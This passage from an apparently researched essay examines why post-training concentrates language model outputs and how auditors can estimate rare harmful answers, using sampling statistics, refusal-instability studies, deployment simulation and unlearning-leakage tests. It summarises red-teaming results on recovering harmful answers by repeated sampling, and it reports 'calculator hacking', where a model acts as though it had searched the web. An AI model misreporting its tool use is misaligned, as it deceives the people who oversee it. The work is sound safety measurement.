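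*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the concentration of outputs to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual "reverse" KL is often said to settle on one peak of a distribution, while "forward" KL penalises a model for missing any peak. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this kind of explanation. They say the intuition comes from models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model can represent many peaks at once, so the shape of the target matters more than the direction of the divergence. They also found that a forward KL penalty can lead to a concentrated optimum.

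The gaps in finished models can be very large. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests in which models had to choose evenly among several options. More than 94% of calls returned the same option, and on some prompts the favourite scored over 14 nats higher than its rival. A 14-nat gap means odds of about 1.2 million to one at temperature 1 and still about 1,100 to one at temperature 2, which helps explain why janus could not restore variety by raising the temperature.

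### Narrow examples, rejected answers and familiar text

SFT has no reward, but it can still narrow a model's outputs. It raises the probability of the example answers, which lowers the probability of other answers because probabilities must sum to 1. If the examples resemble each other, so will the model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this happened to Olmo 3 Think, whose examples came from two related teacher models.

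Rare outputs may also be missing from the examples. An answer that the teachers give once in ten million times has only about a one in five chance of appearing in 2.3 million examples. If it doesn't appear, SFT would neither preserve it nor specifically teach the model to avoid it, so its probability could fall or rise depending on what the model learned from similar examples.

DPO adds another pressure. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimises

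Loss = −ln σ(β · m), where m = ln(P(w)/P₀(w)) − ln(P(l)/P₀(l))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and m measures how far training has moved the preferred answer up relative to the rejected one. The loss depends only on m. Suppose both answers start at 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.01%. The loss falls, although the model now gives both answers less often. The missing probability, about 15 percentage points, goes to answers that this comparison did not cover. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier research that found that DPO suppresses rejected answers and that probability can move to unintended ones.

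If training only compares this one pair, the loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. A larger β makes the loss flatten out sooner, but there is still no point at which the rejected answer should stop losing probability. Long DPO training could therefore push a rejected answer's probability well below the level the formula for P* gives for any fixed difference in reward.

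People's taste for familiar text may narrow models further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and describe the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln P₀(y | x) + noise

The first term is the answer's real usefulness, and α measures how much raters favour text to which a base model assigns high probability. Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias with 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings, in which both answers in each pair had the same correctness score. Raters still tended to judge the more probable answer more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models.

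Putting this reward into the formula raises the reference probability to a power:

P*(y | x) ∝ P₀(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

For equally useful answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose a base model tells four equally good jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If γ is 5, the probabilities become about 79%, 19%, 2.5% and 0.08%. Better reward models would not solve the problem, because a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce their bias.

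Zhang and colleagues show that the bias exists more convincingly than they show how much collapse it causes. They estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so their estimates do not give a value for γ. Even when two answers are equally correct, raters may also prefer the more typical one partly because it is clearer. The bias would make strange harmful answers rarer, but it would favour harmful answers that are common in human writing, such as stereotypes, if the rest of the reward did not penalise them enough.

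None of these pressures guarantees collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs were more varied than the target data for some combinations of model and dataset.

### The training signal fades as an output becomes rare

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own samples, so it can directly penalise a harmful answer only if the model gives one during training. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Answers that score above the average become more probable, and those that score below it become less probable. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *F-GRPO* that the rewards provide no signal if every answer in the group gets the same score.

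At a probability of 2.4 in a million, a harmful answer would appear in about one group of eight in 52,000. If developers trained on 100,000 such prompts, they could expect to see it about twice. In the worked example, the remaining harmful answers also lower the average reward by only 0.0000024. *TAP* (2026) therefore proposes giving the worst answers in each group more weight, but this can help only if the group contains a bad answer. Developers can also search for bad answers deliberately.

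The signal weakens even before harmful answers disappear from the samples. In the simplified model that Plyusov and colleagues analyse, each update changes an output's score by an amount proportional to the output's own probability. If there are only two possible answers and the harmful one has a small probability p, its average path under this rule is approximately

1/p after t updates ≈ 1/p at the start + c · t

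The constant c depends on the learning rate and the difference in reward. Each halving of p takes twice as long as the one before. If p starts at 5%, reaching 2.4 in a million would take more than 400 times as many updates as reaching one in a thousand. A real model may improve faster, because learning to refuse one harmful request can also make it refuse others. But training that stops after a fixed number of steps could easily leave harmful answers more common than they would be at the optimum.

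The same process can drive out good answers. Plyusov and colleagues studied rare correct answers, and calculated how often a group contains both right and wrong answers but misses a particular rare kind of right answer. If N is the group size, μ the chance that an answer is correct and τ the chance that it is of the rare correct kind, the probability is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

If half of all answers are correct, including a rare kind that makes up 1% of all answers, then 49% of groups of two contain both correct and incorrect answers but miss the rare kind. The figure is 92% for groups of eight and 72% for groups of 32. In these groups, the update favours only the common correct answers. Very small groups do less damage because they often produce no update, and very large ones because they usually include the rare answer. In a simulation with 128,000 possible outputs, the total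 probability of correct outputs rose at every group size, but at medium sizes that probability became concentrated on fewer of them.

Sampling also favors common answers when the rewards are equal. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026) note in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* that each correct answer in a group gets the same credit, so the total credit for one kind of answer depends on how often it appears. If a group contains five 1s, two 2s and one badly formatted reply, the 1s together get two and a half times as much credit as the 2s. This would make 1 even more common in the next group. This effect probably helps explain why nearly all of GX-Chen and colleagues' ordinary runs settled on a single number.

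*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that real training does not simply follow the formula. If answers are either right or wrong, the formula multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, which is at least 1, so training should never lower a model's chance of finding a right answer in a given number of attempts. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with at least 1,024 attempts per question in their main tests. One trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model had missed, but missed 175 that the starting model had solved. On a task of counting animals' legs, another trained model answered 28% of questions correctly on the first attempt, while its starting model answered 4%. After 1,024 attempts, the starting model had solved 40% and the trained model 30%.

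Despite these losses, the model may still be able to give the right answer. An answer that never appears in 8,192 attempts could still have a probability as high as one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. But it may be too rare for later training to recover. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports this problem in two model families. Reinforcement learning on one task, such as mathematics, could make the behaviour needed for another so rare that further training had few chances to reward it. Keeping the model close to its starting point helped only partly.

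Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty reduced diversity, which also conflicts with the formula. The formula therefore helps explain why collapse happens, but it is not a reliable way to predict how much diversity will remain after a particular training run.

### Does post-training preserve every possible output?

The support of a model is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call a training method support-preserving if every answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards:

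If P₀(y | x) > 0, then P(y | x) > 0

They say this covers RLHF and methods like DPO and exponential reweighting, as long as nothing sets a probability to exactly zero. Their first theorem assumes that training multiplies the probability of essentially every harmful answer by a number above zero, and concludes that the total probability of harm stays above zero if it started above zero. The theorem is correct, but its conclusion is nearly the same as its assumption. It does not show whether a particular training method meets the condition.

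The formula that turns token scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero for a finite score. As Wu and colleagues note, a trained model therefore gives some probability to every finite answer that the generation rules permit. Rounding could turn a probability into zero, but with ordinary 32-bit numbers this would take a gap of roughly 100 nats between two tokens' scores, far more than the 14 nats in the tests of even choices.

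However, we learn very little about risk from knowing that an output remains possible. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens might give every token the same probability. It would then produce any particular 50-token answer, harmful or not, with a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰. By this standard, every harmful text is possible for every language model. In practice, the risk depends on whether the probability is 2.4 in a million or 10⁻²⁵⁰, and on whether a different prompt can raise it.

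The same weakness affects claims that a KL penalty protects diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that a model cannot collapse, because every action keeps a nonzero probability. But in GX-Chen and colleagues' example, both answers remain possible while one is 10⁴³ times as probable as the other, so no one would ever see the less probable answer.

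Dutt and colleagues also argue that if a safety filter can query the model only a limited number of times, q, for each prompt, it cannot reduce the remaining harm rate to zero. This cannot hold for every filter, because one that always refuses would let nothing harmful through, though it would also be useless. If the filter has to return one of the model's answers, some risk remains because all q answers could be harmful, but that risk may be tiny. If each of four independent answers has a 2.4 in a million chance of being harmful, the chance that all four are harmful is about 3 × 10⁻²³.

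Their experiments tested filters that use simple rules to choose the safest of up to 64 answers per prompt, sampled from several models. With one filter, the rate of answers labelled harmful fell from 42% to 26% for a small Llama model and from 24% to 9% for a large Nemotron model. The labels came from keyword rules, which can mistake harmless text for harmful text and miss harm expressed in other words. The filters left some apparent harm within the 64-query limit, though the Nemotron rate was still falling between 16 and 64 queries. The experiments did not compare a base model with its post-trained version, so they do not show that post-training can never remove a harmful output.

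### Training without a KL penalty

Some developers leave out the KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think had none. As β approaches zero in the formula, the probability of every answer except those with the highest reward also approaches zero. Perfect training without a penalty would therefore delete any harmful answer that scored below the best one.

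*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' mathematics, despite the title of their paper. In their formula, outputs become more concentrated when the penalty is too weak to counter differences in reward.

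Actual training stops before it reaches this limit. In an idealised method, each update multiplies the probability of every answer, sampled or not, by exp(ηr), where η is the learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After n updates, the result equals the optimum with a penalty of β = 1/(nη). With η at 0.01, 1,000 updates would lower the harmful answers in the earlier example from 5% to the same 2.4 in a million. More updates would lower the figure further, but no finite number would bring it to zero.

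### Decoding can set an output to exactly zero

The clearest way to delete an output is to change how a program samples from the model. Greedy decoding and top-p truncation both give some answers a probability of exactly zero. The claim that outputs keep a nonzero probability after post-training therefore does not apply to the system a user sees.

However, truncation removes a rare answer only if at least one of its tokens is improbable in context. An answer with 20 tokens, each with a 50% probability given the tokens before it, has a total probability of about one in a million. Top-p truncation at 0.95 would keep all of these tokens, so the answer could still appear. Truncation would remove an equally rare answer that depended on a single one-in-a-million token.

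Truncation also leaves the model unchanged, so anyone who can turn it off, or supply the first few words of the harmful answer, may be able to recover the output. If an audit finds no harmful answers under one set of sampling settings, the model may still be able to produce them under another.

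## Is one sample more representative when outputs vary less?

When a model's outputs vary less, one sample is more likely to match its usual answer, but no more likely to show an answer it rarely gives. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand samples, a single sample has a 0.1% chance of showing it, whether the other 99.9% repeat one harmless answer or are spread over a hundred different ones.

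"Representative" can mean close to the model's usual answer, or informative about everything the model might answer. Post-training makes samples more representative in the first sense. The chance that two draws belong to the same mode is Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of mode i. It is 10% for a model with ten equally common modes and 99.8% for a model that gives one answer 99.9% of the time. Written-out reasoning can make the final answer vary even less. Yang and colleagues explain that it pushes the answer later in the text, where fewer next tokens are plausible.

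### More prompts or more repeats?

Auditors often want a model's average harm rate over many prompts. Let pᵢ be the per-prompt harm probability for prompt i, and suppose that these probabilities have an average of μ and a variance of σ² across all the prompts the auditor might have chosen. The auditor picks m prompts at random, samples k answers to each and calculates the share that are harmful. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derive the variance of this kind of estimate for right and wrong answers. The same formula works for harmless and harmful ones:

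Variance = σ²/m + (μ(1 − μ) − σ²)/(m · k)

The term σ²/m is the variance due to which prompts the auditor picked. The rest comes from randomness in the model's answers, because μ(1 − μ) − σ² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance of a single result on prompt i. Drawing more answers per prompt reduces only the variance from the model's answers.

Two hypothetical models are each harmful 10% of the time on average. One always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, while the other fails 10% of the time on every prompt. The table gives the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, for an audit with 100 prompts.

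| Model | 1 answer per prompt | 10 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails on 10% of prompts | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Fails 10% of the time on every prompt | 0.03 | 0.0095 | 0.003 |

With one answer per prompt, σ² cancels out of the formula and both models have a standard error of 0.03. Less variety within each prompt therefore doesn't change the precision of a single-sample audit, as long as the average harm rate stays the same. It does make repeats less useful, so an auditor of a collapsed model learns more by adding prompts. Collecting 1,000 answers from 1,000 different prompts would give a standard error of 0.0095 for either model, while collecting ten answers to each of 100 prompts would leave it at 0.03 for the model that always fails on some of them.

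Real models fall between these extremes. If ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, σ²/(μ(1 − μ)), then k answers to each of m prompts estimate μ only as precisely as m · k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent answers would. At a ρ of 0.5, ten answers to each of 100 prompts are equivalent to about 182 independent answers.

Zhang, Cai and Chen sampled 50 answers to every prompt in four tests of ability, using four post-trained models. On the 541 prompts of IFEval, Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.1%, with a standard error of 1.51 percentage points. With one answer per prompt, the standard error would have been about 1.95 points, so the 49 extra answers per prompt reduced it only modestly. Using twice as many prompts with one answer each would have reduced it to about 1.38 points, with a twenty-fifth as many answers. Repeated sampling helped more on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, where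 50 answers per prompt cut the standard error from about 1.65 points to 1.00.

As answers to each prompt become more uniform, the per-prompt probabilities tend to move towards 0 or 1, which raises ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows this with temperature. In its example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Greedy decoding moves each chance above one half to 1 and each chance below it to 0. This raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and sampling each question repeatedly cannot reduce it.

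Greedy decoding can also change the average score. In another of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering a question correctly ranges from 1/3 to 1, and greedy decoding raises the average score from 67% to 75%. In a safety test, greedy decoding can hide less likely harmful replies.

### Similar prompts are partly repeats

Adding prompts helps less if they resemble each other. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, was three times larger after accounting for questions that share a passage. Collections of harmful prompts have a similar problem, because their writers often produce many versions of a few templates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of prompts is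 29% of the actual number. The correlation would be higher for a model that gives the same stock refusal to every version of a request, so the extra versions would add even less information.

Some reports do not make clear whether they count prompts or answers. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model had responded more harmfully than a fixed refusal in four cases. Those cases were prompts, so the result supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to harmful answers, but it does not give the share of answers that are harmful, which is what users would experience. If only those four prompts led to harmful answers, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers could have been harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

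### When repeats are worth having

Repeated answers are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. Some questions are hard for both models, and subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question removes much of this shared variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of model pairs this way and found that the randomness of the answers usually contributed more to the remaining error than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, comparing models question by question lowered the standard error of the difference from 6 to 4 percentage points, and averaging over repeated answers lowered it to between 1 and 2.

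Wang studied ability rather than harm, and the result depends on how much the answers vary. *Beyond the Singular* and Wang's paper both show that it can still be hard to predict whether a post-trained model will get a hard problem right. In a creative task, by contrast, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes only 11% to 34% of the variance to repeated sampling from the same model with the same prompt. An auditor can measure this share in a small pilot before deciding how to divide the budget.

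The choice of prompts also stops mattering if the auditor cares only about a fixed list, such as known attacks that the developer claims to have blocked, so the σ²/m term drops out. If the model either always fails or never fails on each prompt, one answer per prompt is enough. This is the best case for the view that low diversity makes a model easier to check, but it requires failure probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. An auditor who sees one harmless answer can't tell whether the model never fails on that prompt or fails once in a thousand draws.

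### Entropy barely changes when a rare mode appears

A checker might hope to rule out such surprises by measuring entropy, since a model with very low entropy seems to have little room for them. But a rare mode changes entropy as little as a single rare outcome does. Suppose a model's answers split into a usual group and a separate harmful mode with a probability of ε. The total entropy is

H = h(ε) + (1 − ε) · H_usual + ε · H_harmful

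where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε). H_usual and H_harmful are the entropies within the two groups, and h(ε) is the entropy that comes from the split itself. For an ε of one in a million, h(ε) is about 0.000015 nats. Even if the harmful mode contained an enormous variety of texts, with an entropy of 100 nats, it would add only another 0.0001.

Harmless changes easily hide an effect this small. If a model that answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time shifts to 91% and 9%, its entropy falls by 0.023 nats, about 1,500 times as much as the split adds. The largest falls Yang and colleagues measured at the start of an answer were about 2.3 nats, more than 150,000 times what the split adds. Yet the harmful mode would still produce about a thousand of every billion answers.

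### What a checker can conclude from zero failures

If a model has a harm probability of p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest harm rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, called the rule of three, works well when n is above about 30. Medical researchers use it for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial with no recorded cases of an effect does not show that the drug never causes it.

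| Draws, all harmless | Highest compatible harm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 520 | 0.57%, or 1 in 174 |
| 2,100 | 0.14%, or 1 in 701 |
| 700,000 | 0.00043%, or 1 in 234,000 |

A single harmless answer rules out only very high probabilities of harm, however uniform the model's outputs are. A checker needs about 3,000 harmless answers to the same prompt to show that the probability of a harmful one is below one in a thousand. Some harmful answers appear only after thousands of samples.

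The figure of 520 is the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of one in a thousand would answer 520 independent prompts without a harmful response 59% of the time. With a rate of one in ten thousand, it would do so 95% of the time.

A clean result is still good evidence against common failures. Suppose a checker wants to know whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. Seeing 520 harmless answers multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can support claims about frequent kinds of harm but are far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

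The rule of three assumes independent draws, so repeated answers to the same prompt can make a result with no failures look stronger than it is. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, samples ten answers to each of 542 prompts. If all 5,420 answers were correct and independent, the upper limit on the model's failure rate would be about 1 in 1,800. But if the model always did the same thing on a given prompt, only the 542 prompts would count, and the limit would be about 1 in 181.

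### How often do models change their minds about refusing?

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently four post-trained models refuse harmful requests. The models were from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through each model five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, using a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) for each of the five runs. Each model therefore answered each prompt 20 times, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

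Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one kind of label across the 20 runs. Some of these changes were only between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the average share fell from 25% to 11%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm counted as unstable.

Higher temperatures made the models less consistent. With Llama 3.1 8B, 5% of prompts received different labels across the five seeds at temperature 0, compared with 24% at temperature 1. Larsen also tested how often a single answer from this model matched the most common label for the same prompt, this time with a larger Llama model as the judge:

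| Temperature | Agreement of one answer with the most common label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% |
| All four pooled | 92.5% |

These results support the idea that one sample is a better guide to a model's usual answer when outputs vary less, but they do not show that it is a better guide to risk. Larsen treats the most common label as the truth, so if a model refuses a prompt 17 times and complies three times, the correct label is "refuses" and the three harmful answers count as sampling errors. Larsen recommends ten samples per prompt when pooling temperatures, which raises agreement to 97.8%, but this only makes the majority label more reliable. An auditor who cares about the three harmful answers should record how often the model complied with each prompt.

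In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of a model and a prompt, at least one of the 20 answers complied fully. Larsen calculated that an attacker could expect to succeed in about two attempts for a typical combination in this group. The remaining combinations may not be safe either, because a prompt with a 1% chance of compliance has an 82% chance of producing no compliant answer in 20 draws.

The study did not include base models, so it cannot show whether post-training made refusals more stable. It also could not fully separate changes in the answers from errors by the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text in all five greedy runs for 154 prompts, yet the judge's labels differed across runs for nine of those prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) objects that such research describes instability without estimating how many failures to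 expect under sustained use.

In practice, greedy decoding did not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Llama produced identical text across all five greedy runs for 73% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 18%. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a similar range of 12% to 58% and attributes the variation to batching. A computer processes many prompts together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch changes the order in which it adds numbers. The tiny rounding differences that result can change which token scores highest, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the safety verdicts changed from run to run, although the changes nearly cancelled out in the averages. An auditor who runs a greedy test once therefore sees only one of several possible results.

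### Sampling across real conversations

If new prompts are more useful than repeats, the natural design is to sample one answer to each of very many prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model counts the known kinds. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic to check their forecasts.

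The method also addresses a weakness that adding benchmark prompts cannot fix. Kaur notes that a clean result on test prompts places no limit on the harm rate in actual use unless the two sets of prompts are related in a known way. By one measure of similarity, harmful prompts from two popular benchmarks scored 0.19 when compared with each other and 0.055 when compared with ordinary user queries. Models can also recognise many tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of those from simulated deployments and 5.4% of those from real traffic.

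The researchers tested the method on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

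In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts, and the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Among 13 cases in which the real rate of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, and the existing tests did so in seven.

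For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would be unchanged from the previous model. It did better mainly where rates had changed substantially. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

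Outside auditors do not have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can try the same approach with public ones. The researchers repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so older conversations from different users were still useful for rough estimates.

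Even at this scale, sampling cannot reliably measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI states that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The research paper does not contain this figure, but it is close to the limit of 1 in 234,000 that the rule of three gives for 700,000 harmless replies. At a rate of 1 in 200,000, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, which is too few for a useful estimate of the rate and which an audit could easily miss.

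The paper sets a stricter threshold for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appears at least ten times. Because the number of cases in a sample varies by chance, the expected number must be about 20 for them to be confident of seeing ten. In the 700,000 conversations they sampled after GPT-5.4's release, 20 cases would be a rate of about 1 in 35,000. The forecast for GPT-5.4 used about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. By the same reasoning, an audit of that many simulated replies would reliably discover only behaviour that occurs in at least 1 in 10,000 replies.

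A service with a billion messages could therefore produce up to 100,000 examples of a harmful behaviour that such an audit could not reliably find before release. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and correcting the estimate for the resulting bias. This is one of several ways to estimate rates too low to sample directly.

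## Are rare harmful outputs removed or only made less frequent?

Most of the harmful outputs that researchers have tried to remove from language models became less frequent but did not disappear. Some reappeared when researchers sampled thousands of answers, some when a prompt resembled particular training examples, and some after further training on harmless data. The few results that look more like removal come from narrow tests or from models that also lost useful abilities.

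If a model used to answer a prompt harmfully and now passes a test, one of three things may have happened:

- The behaviour is gone.
- The behaviour is improbable on this prompt, and the test drew too few answers to show it.
- The behaviour survives on other prompts that the test did not include.

A harmful behaviour can be considered removed if the model shows it no more often, on any prompt, than a similar model that never learned it, and learns it no faster if trained to show it. Requiring a probability of exactly zero would not work, because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability. A single test that finds no harmful outputs cannot establish that the behaviour has been removed, but further tests can help to show whether it was removed or only made less frequent.

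| State of the behaviour | More answers to the same prompt | New prompts | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | No more failures than in the comparison model | No more failures than in the comparison model | Returns no faster than the comparison model learns it |
| Improbable on this prompt | Failures appear eventually | The rate may rise or fall | May return quickly |
| Survives on other prompts | Few failures or none | Frequent failures when the right cue is present | May return quickly |

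### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeating a harmful request is enough to get a harmful answer. They used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set that covers categories such as fraud and hateful content, without adding jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training). For each request, they collected one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at temperature 1 from each of five safety-tuned models. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

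| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo 3 answered one request harmfully in the greedy test and about 56 under repeated sampling. With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5 7B did, but after 1,000 samples it had answered more. A developer who chose between the two models using a short test could therefore pick the one that answers more requests harmfully in heavy use.

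The last column counts requests that drew at least one harmful answer, so the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B does not mean that the model usually complied. If every request had the same chance of drawing a harmful answer, a chance of about 1.3 in 10,000 per answer would produce that 74%. By the rule of three, 10,000 harmless answers to a request are compatible with a harm rate as high as about 1 in 3,300, so on the other 82% of requests to Olmo 3, the behaviour could be either gone or rarer than that.

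All five models are small and open, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. None writes out its reasoning before it answers, and each request was a single message. Larger commercial models may give harmful answers much less often. Angell and colleagues did not test the base models, so their results show that harmful answers remain after post-training but not how much post-training reduced them.

### Could the judge have made the mistakes?

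With 10,000 answers per request, even a judge that wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of the requests. These false alarms can distort results when researchers count an attack as successful if the judge flags any answer. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack that had seemed the most successful became the least successful after a correction for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

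Automatic judges also differ in which answers they label harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight of them to the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under attack. People had labelled 4.6% of the answers as successful attacks, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Changing the threshold on one judge's five-point scale lowered its figure from 4.6% to 1.3%. In an example from Angell and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused a request about forged identity documents in one draw and offered general steps in another. Their judge scored the second answer at 0.75, which is exactly their threshold.

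However, judge errors are unlikely to explain the whole effect. The eight judges in *What Counts as Attack Success?* all rejected the same 918 answers and disagreed on only 112, so plain refusals probably cause few false alarms. For Olmo 3, 17.9% of the requests appeared to fail, so if false alarms were equally likely on every request, their rate could be no higher than 2 in 100,000. Other models may write more ambiguous answers that mislead the judge more often, so the exact percentages are less certain than the finding that repetition reveals harmful answers.

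### Forgotten facts that return

Experiments on unlearning allow a more direct comparison with a model that never learned the unwanted material. Unlearning is training that tries to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as private information or hazardous science. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested whether the knowledge comes back when someone samples several answers. Their measure, also called leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers:

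leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

Each score S is between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the forgotten answer a response reveals. If every score is either 0 or 1 and each response leaks with probability p, leak@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

To estimate it, the researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that leak. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one leak:

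Estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one answer in 200 leaks, the estimate is 0.5% for k = 1 and 64% for k = 128. For scores that can take values between 0 and 1, they sort the scores from s₁ to s_n, set s₀ to 0 and calculate

Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) · (1 − C(j − 1, k)/C(n, k))

Each term multiplies an increase in the score by the chance that a random group of k answers reaches it. Drawing just k answers and taking the highest score would also be right on average, but the result would vary more between attempts.

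The first test used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers took a Llama 3.2 1B model trained on all 200 authors and applied unlearning for 20 of them. They then sampled 200 answers to each of the 400 questions about those 20, at temperature 1 without truncation. A classifier gave an answer a score of 1 if it implied the correct answer. The table shows leak@k as a percentage.

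| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| NPO+ENT | 24.6% | 58.9% | 76.4% |
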